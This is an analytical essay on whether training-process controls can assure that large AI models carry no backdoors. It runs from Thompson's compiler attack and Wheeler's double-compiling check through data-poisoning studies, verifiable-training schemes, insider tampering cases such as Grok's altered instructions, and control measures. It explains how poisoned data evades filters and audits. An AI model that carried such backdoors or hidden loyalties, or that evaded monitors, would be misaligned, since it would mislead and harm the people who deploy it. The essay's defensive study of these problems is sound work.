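Records of a process can be accurate and still mislead if someone has tampered with the tools. Ken Thompson gave the classic example in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into an executable, which the computer runs. A cautious buyer might read all the source code, compile it and assume that the executable does what the source says.

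Thompson altered a compiler to recognise the source code of Unix's login program and add a backdoor while translating it. The login program would then accept a password Thompson knew, as well as the user's own. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this change, so he made a second one to hide it.

The compiler was written in the same language that it translated, so programmers used the existing compiler to build each new version. Thompson's second change made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes into the new version. He compiled this altered source once, installed the resulting executable as the official compiler, and restored the original source code. Anyone who then built a new compiler from the clean source would get one with both changes, and that compiler would put the backdoor into every login program with, in Thompson's words, "no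 trace in source anywhere".

Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they did not totally create themselves. He credited the idea to an earlier Air Force study of another operating system, Multics. The security writer Bruce Schneier recalls in *Countering "Trusting Trust"* that security experts believed for many years that there was no defence.

### Compiling twice

Wheeler, in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes a defence that he first published in 2005 and proved formally in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. In the simplest case, the auditor has the compiler's source code, s, and a suspect executable, A, which its makers say they built by compiling s with an identical copy of A. The auditor also has an unrelated compiler, T, that can translate the same language. The check has three steps:

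1. Compile s with T. Call the result B.
2. Compile s again, this time with B. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

A and B will usually look quite different, because T translates code differently than A does. But if nobody has tampered with A, both implement s, so they should produce identical executables from the same source code. A produced a copy of itself from s, and B produced C from s, so A and C should match exactly. Thompson's compiler would fail this check, because A would have inserted the backdoor while compiling s and B would not.

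The method needs a second compiler because if the auditor compiled s with A, the result would match A exactly, including any backdoor. The second compiler can contain a backdoor of its own, as long as that backdoor doesn't affect this check. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in a coordinated way, which is difficult because the auditor can choose the second compiler after the attack or write a new one.

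The compiler under test must also produce exactly the same bytes whenever it translates the same source with the same settings. An honest compiler that added the current time to each executable or made random choices would also fail the comparison, so a mismatch would not be evidence of tampering. Programmers can usually prevent this, for example by fixing the seed that determines the random choices. T's output can vary from run to run, because the check depends on what B does, not on B's exact bytes.

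Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that contained a deliberate backdoor. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source code, so somebody still has to read the source. In 2016, programmers discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was adding code to their programs that reported data about how those programs were used. Wheeler notes that his method would not typically detect something like that. But it lets reviewers read the source code, as programmers do every day, instead of the executable, which is nearly impossible to read.

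### Following the rules and having evidence

The National Research Council's study is also the best-known critique of certifying software by its process. It explains that the method works for factories because they make the same item over and over. Testing a sample shows how good the process is, which indicates how good the untested items are. Software developers rarely make the same thing twice, so the method does not transfer easily to software. The Council accepts that a better process can lead to better software, but finds the correlation too weak to count as evidence that a particular program is dependable. Even an organisation with the best process can produce a seriously flawed program.

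A careful process can also implement the wrong requirement perfectly. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy winds, slid on the wet runway for nine seconds before its reverse thrust became available, and ran off the end. The software allowed reverse thrust only when the landing gear on both sides was compressed, which the designers took as a sign that the aircraft was on the ground. The software met its specification exactly, so tracing every line of code to a requirement would not have revealed that the requirement was wrong.

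The council also worries that companies may follow a standard and then claim their software is dependable without offering direct evidence, and that excessive documentation can itself do harm. It recommends that developers make explicit claims about what the software will and will not do, and support each with evidence. The National Academies summarise this approach as treating software as "guilty until proven innocent". The makers of a radiotherapy machine, for example, might claim that the beam never exceeds a certain intensity, and support this with tests of a mechanical part that limits it.

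But the council considers testing finished products inadequate too. It thinks that developers will generally have to gather strong evidence while they are building the software, because doing so afterwards is rarely feasible. A rigorous process also connects the evidence to the product, since without one nobody can be sure that customers are running the same program that the developer tested. In *Sufficient Evidence?*, a set of slides about the study, John Rushby calls process and testing "necessary but not sufficient".

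The ninth premise is therefore correct, but process evidence does not automatically make up for what tests can't show. It is strongest in heat sterilisation, where a well-understood physical law allows the state of every vial to be inferred from a few measurements. It is much weaker in software, where the link between good practice and good programs is known mostly from experience.

### Error and malice

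Most of these regimes are designed to prevent mistakes by people trying to do good work. The FDA's guidance, for example, is about bacteria and human error. The temperature record from a steriliser is good evidence that the heat killed the bacteria, but it doesn't show that nobody added a poison that survives heat. Controls designed to catch errors measure what errors usually affect, and a saboteur can change something else.

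The maker also supplies much of the evidence. Drug companies keep their own batch records, and aviation companies trace their own code to their own requirements. Regulators do check, and the FDA, for example, has an inspection programme for sterile manufacturing. But orderly records are better evidence against carelessness than against dishonesty, since a company willing to sabotage its product may also be willing to falsify its records.

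A lone insider at an honest company has less freedom. Colleagues who know nothing of the plan write and check many of the records, and an independent reviewer would have to overlook the change or join in. The rules that aviation developers follow to catch one another's mistakes could therefore also catch some sabotage. But nobody designed them for that, and the safety record doesn't show how well they would work.

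The Common Criteria take attackers into account, but the National Research Council found in 2007 that security certificates did not justify confidence that most attacks on a product would fail. It called for new schemes that focus more on what an attacker might do, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

Wheeler's check is unusual because it can work even if the compiler's makers are lying about how they built the executable. The auditor repeats the build with a tool the makers did not choose, so there is no need to trust their records. However, the makers have to hand over all the source code, and their compiler has to give the same result every time. That consistency is much easier to achieve with a compiler than in training a large AI model.

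## What could controls over training guarantee, and where would they fail?

The tenth premise is that controls over how a developer trains a model can provide assurance that inspection cannot. Wheeler's compiler check is a good example, because an outsider repeats the process and gets the same result. Most controls on AI training only involve restricting who can change the data, code and weights, recording the changes, or having someone review the data.

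### Records and access

An attacker could train a poisoned model separately and substitute it for the approved one. A hash of the approved file would expose the swap, and Banerjee and Aarne want the machines that run the model to check the hash regularly, ideally through a channel built into the hardware. This check doesn't work during training, because the weights change at every step, so there is no approved hash to compare them with.

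Banerjee and Aarne also want at least two people to approve every change to a dataset and every new model, and logs to be kept on storage that nobody can overwrite. Two-person approval is evidence that nobody acted alone, but its value depends on the second person's honesty and attention. If 1 employee in 100 would help an attacker, a reviewer picked at random is honest 99% of the time. But an insider who can choose the reviewer will choose a friend or somebody too busy to look closely. Even a careful reviewer may approve a million new training examples without noticing the few hundred that implant a backdoor.

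Software companies have a standard for this kind of record called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which Google introduced in 2021. At its lowest level, the producer supplies provenance, a record of what went into a program and how it was built. At the next level, the service that builds the program signs the record. At the level above that, the people whose code the service builds must be unable to forge the signature. A developer could keep similar records of a model's data, code and starting weights. These records would prove where everything came from, but they could be accurate even if the dataset was poisoned.

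A complete record of training would also be enormous. One copy of a model with 70 billion weights takes about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so saving a copy after each of 100,000 steps would take 14 million gigabytes, not counting the other data needed to resume training. Hashes of those copies would fit in about three megabytes and can prove that a file hasn't changed since training, but nobody can restart training from a hash. Developers therefore save full checkpoints only occasionally.

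### Reviewing the training data

Reading the training data can work well when the poison is blatant, as Lamerton and Roger found, but an attacker may need very little poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text, designed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. For the largest model, the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text.

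That model was trained on 260 billion tokens. If an average document had 1,000 tokens, about one document in a million would be poisoned, and a reviewer would have to read about three million random documents for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

A developer can instead run an automatic filter over all the training text. Banerjee and Aarne consider a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text, and a future model trained on 100 trillion tokens. The attacker would have to plant about 250,000 documents for 250 to get through. At the average length in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, the planted documents would contain 420 million tokens, only 0.0004% of the total. If the filter also wrongly discarded 1% of clean text, the developer would lose a trillion tokens.

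This calculation assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a model nearly 400 times larger than any in the experiment. It also assumes that the filter catches each document independently. An insider who had tested the poison against the filter might need only the original 250.

The result also concerns a very simple payload. Matsuoka points out that it doesn't show that 250 documents could plant a complex behaviour, such as stealing data, in a leading model. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training gradually weakened a related backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. In Hu and colleagues' experiment on AI agents, a backdoor planted with 2,500 documents hardly survived later training. The 250 figure is therefore a reason to distrust random sampling, but not a good estimate of what a serious attack would need.

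Outsiders can get text into a real company's training data. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text later let users get around the model's safety rules.

Filters that look for harmful text can miss poisoned text that seems harmless. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning". They gave a model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers acquired the same trait. Also in 2025, Betley and colleagues showed that a model can acquire an "inductive backdoor" by generalising from examples that contain neither the trigger nor the payload. One of their models learned the aims of the good Terminator from the later films, then adopted the murderous aims of the first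 film's Terminator when told that the year was 1984. Banerjee and Aarne also describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge couldn't identify the poisoned examples even after being told exactly how the attack worked. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects any of these three methods.

Recording where training data came from can help when reading the data doesn't reveal a problem. Subliminal learning works only when the model that wrote the data and the model trained on it share a base model, so a developer who records which model wrote each synthetic example can treat those from the same base with more suspicion. The traits transmitted in subliminal learning experiments are also simple, and Banerjee suggests in *Secretly Loyal AIs* that the signal may be too weak to transmit something as complex as a secret loyalty.

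### Repeating part of the training

Records and filters don't prove to an outsider that the developer trained the model on the data it declared. The outsider can check this by repeating some of the training. In proof-of-learning, a scheme Jia and colleagues published in 2021, the trainer keeps the settings, the order of the data and a series of checkpoints. A verifier picks a few segments, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, trains on the recorded data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed running such checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, so that the trainer could keep its data and weights secret.

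The comparison is hard because the same training produces slightly different weights on different types of GPU, the chips developers use for training. GPUs round their results, and different types add numbers in different orders. A chip that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Such differences accumulate over a training run.

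Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, allow for this with a tolerance, ε. They accept a segment if

distance between repeated and reported weights ÷ distance the weights moved in the segment < ε

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect very small changes to the weights, which may be enough for an attacker to implant a backdoor.

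*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to eliminate the differences between GPUs. The trainer calculates with more digits than the model needs, then rounds. Whenever another GPU might have rounded the other way, the trainer records the direction and the auditor copies it. With this method, the weights of two small models matched exactly across three types of GPU. If the auditor's weights differ from the trainer's, the two sides compare hashes from halfway through training, then from the middle of the half where they first disagree, and so on. Twenty comparisons can find the first step where they differ among a million. A single honest auditor can expose a dishonest trainer, but has to repeat the entire training run.

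Repeating a large model's entire training run is too expensive, so Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, divided the work. The researchers, who work for Gensyn, a company that offers AI training services, trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters using software that always adds numbers in the same order. Anyone can repeat a single step on an ordinary computer and should get exactly the same bits. The researchers hope many volunteers will together check the run's roughly 85,000 steps. If the volunteers picked steps at random, covering every step at least once would take about a million checks on average.

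An auditor who checks only a sample can easily miss a small amount of tampering. If s of N steps are checked and k are bad, the chance of picking at least one bad step is

1 − C(N − k, s) ÷ C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, calculate that checking 10 of 200 steps has a 41% chance of hitting one of ten bad steps, but only a 5% chance of hitting a single bad one. For a 95% chance of hitting a single bad step, the auditor would have to check 190. An insider who edited a few neurons between two steps, as in Microsoft's Lazarus study, would leave only one bad step.

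Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds of catching tampering by concentrating the audit on steps where the reported error or the size of the weight change looked unusual. They tested this on six 200-step runs, three for each of two kinds of tampering. The suspicious steps included 9 of the 15 in which the researchers had used the wrong learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 in which they had skipped an update. The trainer also supplies the reports, so a dishonest trainer could make a bad step look ordinary. The trainer must commit to the whole record before learning which steps the auditor will repeat. Otherwise, it could make sure only those steps were correct.

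### Undeclared data and chosen random numbers

Choi and colleagues also found a cheap way to check that a model was trained on its declared data. Immediately after a language model trains on a piece of text, it predicts that text unusually well. They measure this as

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the training text

and look for a jump at the checkpoint where the trainer claims to have used the text. Testing 1% of the data is enough to expose many faked or skipped segments.

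The method can't reveal data that the trainer didn't declare, because the verifier doesn't know what text to test. Repeating a segment of training can reveal undeclared data if there is enough of it. In an experiment with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the difference was visible when undeclared computer code made up 5% of one segment. Choi and colleagues accept that their protocol would miss small additions and therefore can't detect a planted backdoor. A few hundred documents in a long training run would be such an addition. Repeating the right step exactly would catch even one undeclared document, which is the main advantage of the more expensive methods.

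*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) offers a compromise in which the system takes a quick fingerprint of the weights at every training step, signs it, and repeats an occasional step. Outsiders can then ask whether a particular text was used in training. In the fast version, an obfuscated program on the trainer's own computers makes the signatures. If the trainer can reverse-engineer that program, it can forge the record.

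All these schemes also have to control the random numbers that set a model's starting weights and the order of its data. Otherwise a dishonest trainer could choose "random" starting weights close to the model it wanted, or arrange the data so that honest training led there. An auditor who repeated the steps would find nothing wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues' random-number backdoor exploits the same gap. Choi and colleagues close it by calculating the random seed from the data:

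seed = H( H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r )

Here H is a hash function, the d's are the training examples, and r is a number the trainer can vary to allow several runs. Changing one letter of one example produces an unrelated seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the examples. The trainer therefore can't tailor the data to a known starting point.

This doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its data during training, so nobody can hash that data in advance. This is a serious gap because developers now rely on reinforcement learning in the last stages of training.

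### Proof without repetition

A zero-knowledge proof would in principle let a trainer keep its data and weights secret without a trusted auditor. It is a cryptographic proof that someone carried out a calculation correctly, and it reveals nothing else about the calculation. But proofs of training are slow to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a small image network, though Srivastava and colleagues give 22 minutes. At 15 minutes a step, proving 85,000 steps would take nearly two and a half years, for a network less than a hundredth the size of the OPEN-1B model.

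Proving is much faster when fine-tuning changes only a small add-on to the model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, so 10,000 steps would take two to four days.

Liang and colleagues call it impractical to prove the full training of a language model. In their method, the trainer instead commits to a finished model, the auditor chooses some test text, and the trainer proves the model's score on it. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. But this only tests the finished model, so a backdoored model can get a normal score with a valid proof.

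| Method | Largest language model tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation tests with a certified seed | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of the original computing, plus any repeated segments |
| Recorded rounding decisions | 117 million, fine-tuning | Training takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the audit repeats all of it |
| Fingerprints with occasional repetition | 2 billion | Training takes up to 1.19 times as long |
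| Exact repetition on matching hardware | 14 billion, fine-tuning | Training takes 13% to 50% longer at 7 billion parameters, plus the audit |
| Exact repetition on any hardware | 1.6 billion | About five times optimised training |

The leading models are far larger than any of these. A fivefold increase in cost would be too much for most companies, but a government buying a model for sensitive work might accept a 19% increase.

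### Exact records of poisoned training

If a developer published all its data, and auditors repeated every step and got the same weights, that would rule out swapped files, secret edits and undeclared data. The model could still have a backdoor, because someone could have poisoned the declared data. Xia and colleagues state that their audit cannot detect this. Donaghy and colleagues likewise write that their method doesn't remove a model's biases, though it identifies exactly which data they could have come from.

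Wheeler's check on compilers has the same limit, but it leaves source code to be read, and programmers can do that. The OPEN-1B model was trained on 400 billion tokens, or roughly 300 billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 2,300 years to read it all, and might still not recognise an inductive backdoor.

An exact record of the training data is still valuable because it lets developers inspect text, which people and other AI models can read, instead of weights, which nobody can read. Developers can also recheck old data, as they can old weights, when researchers discover a new kind of poisoning.

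Records can also help establish intent. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed model that consulted one person's views before answering some political questions. The model was xAI's Grok 4, and the person was Elon Musk, who owns the company. xAI called the behaviour unintended. Examining the model cannot settle whether it was, but a full history of its training data and instructions could support or contradict xAI's explanation.

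### When the insider runs the controls

Insiders have interfered with AI systems or been accused of it. ByteDance sued a former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), alleging sabotage, but denied reports that the damage exceeded $10 million. If the allegation is true, an intern was able to change code that affected his colleagues' work without anyone stopping him first. A successful backdoor would be harder to notice than sabotage that makes training runs fail, because it causes no failures for colleagues to investigate.

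In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies to unrelated questions on X. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions and acknowledged that someone had bypassed its code review. It promised to publish the instructions and to stop employees from changing them without review. Users noticed the change quickly because it affected so many replies.

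The person who changed Grok's instructions didn't need to alter its weights. Banerjee and Aarne point out that altered instructions could also contain the trigger for a backdoor, so a developer has to protect them as carefully as the weights. The review that this person got around was a rule, with no technical barrier to enforce it. If the machines running Grok had rejected any instructions without two valid signatures, getting around the review would have required a second person or a stolen key.

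Senior insiders are harder to control. Banerjee and Aarne warn that executives can often override security rules, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the people who would investigate them. Junior engineers have less authority, but they work directly with the data and the weights. A log protects against an engineer who can't alter it, but much less against a chief executive who can order the security team to replace it.

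One remedy is for the company to send hashes of the data, code and checkpoints to an outside body during training. If the company later altered those records, the hashes would no longer match. This wouldn't stop an executive from ordering poisoned data to be added openly under an innocent description, but it would preserve the evidence.

Insiders may also tamper with the data filters. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing the work so that few people know the whole system, and regularly adding examples that the filters should catch. If those examples get through, somebody may have weakened a filter. But dividing the work makes the filters harder to improve and gives more power to the few people who understand the whole system.

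AI agents make controls over training more urgent. If agents write the training code, prepare the data and review each other's work, approval by two agents may provide little more assurance than approval by one, because two copies of the same model could share a backdoor. At least one approval would have to come from a person or an unrelated model.

### What researchers propose and what the law requires

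Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining four kinds of defence: securing the systems used for training, auditing the data, auditing the model, and controlling what the model can do after release. They consider all four seriously underdeveloped. They also want the US government to run exercises in which intelligence agencies test developers' security and private companies try to poison the developers' models. Their other proposals are voluntary NIST security standards, a centre for sharing information about threats, and new research programmes.

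The position paper on secret loyalties sets out a five-part research agenda: building test models with hidden loyalties, measuring how well existing defences work on them, finding out which attacks are feasible, protecting the monitoring systems, and looking for ways to detect and remove a loyalty after training. Its recommendations for developers include strict limits on access to the training process, for executives as well as engineers.

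Forethought argues that companies should prevent anyone from swapping a deployed model, audit each model after training, and keep a tamper-proof record of all training data. In January 2026 it suspected that leading companies reliably did only the audits. It thought they would more likely than not do all three by the time poisoning could cause a catastrophe, partly because AI would help with the engineering. Banerjee thinks that most of the security measures need little new research and that the bottleneck is getting companies to adopt them.

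Companies' published security commitments have focused on theft. For example, when Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, the measures it described included two-person authorisation for access to model weights and limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Two-person authorisation also makes the weights harder to alter, but limiting outgoing data doesn't stop poisoned data from coming in.

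The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity. They must also document where their training data came from and how they selected it. For high-risk AI systems, the Act mentions data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. The Act doesn't require a record that would let an outsider repeat the training.

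California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which must include how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. This requirement covers an insider who edits the weights, but it fits data poisoning less well, because the company's own authorised training makes the change.

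### Limiting what the model may do

Because neither inspection nor training controls can rule out every backdoor, Banerjee and Aarne argue that operators should also limit the damage a compromised model could do, an approach researchers call AI control. Operators can do this without knowing whether the model has a backdoor. They give the model only the permissions its task requires, run it in an isolated environment, record its actions, and have something other than the model check the important ones.

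How well isolation works depends on the payload. The coding agents in Zhan and colleagues' experiment tried to send secret credentials to an attacker. An agent that has no credentials and can't reach the internet can't do this, whatever the trigger. Wang and Mannby's model wrote code with hidden security holes. Isolation wouldn't prevent this attack because the operator wants to use the code elsewhere, so someone would still have to review the code to find the holes.

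A secretly loyal model that gives advice would be even harder to contain, because it needs no special permissions to recommend one supplier over another, and its advice may look reasonable. Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying models from several developers and using them to check each other's work. An insider at one company would then have to corrupt a second company's model too. But developers collect much of the same public text, so an outsider's poisoned web pages could end up in both models' training data.

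Monitoring adds little protection if the same insider can change both the model and the system that monitors it. The secret-loyalties agenda therefore recommends that governments get their evaluation tools from someone other than the company whose models they are evaluating.

Restrictions also make a model less useful, and buyers increasingly want agents that can act without waiting for approval. But an operator can restrict some uses more than others. A backdoor in a model that summarises public documents can do limited harm, while one in a model that helps train its successor could spread to every later version. A developer could let the summarising model run freely and require people to approve every change the other model makes to training data, even if that slows research.
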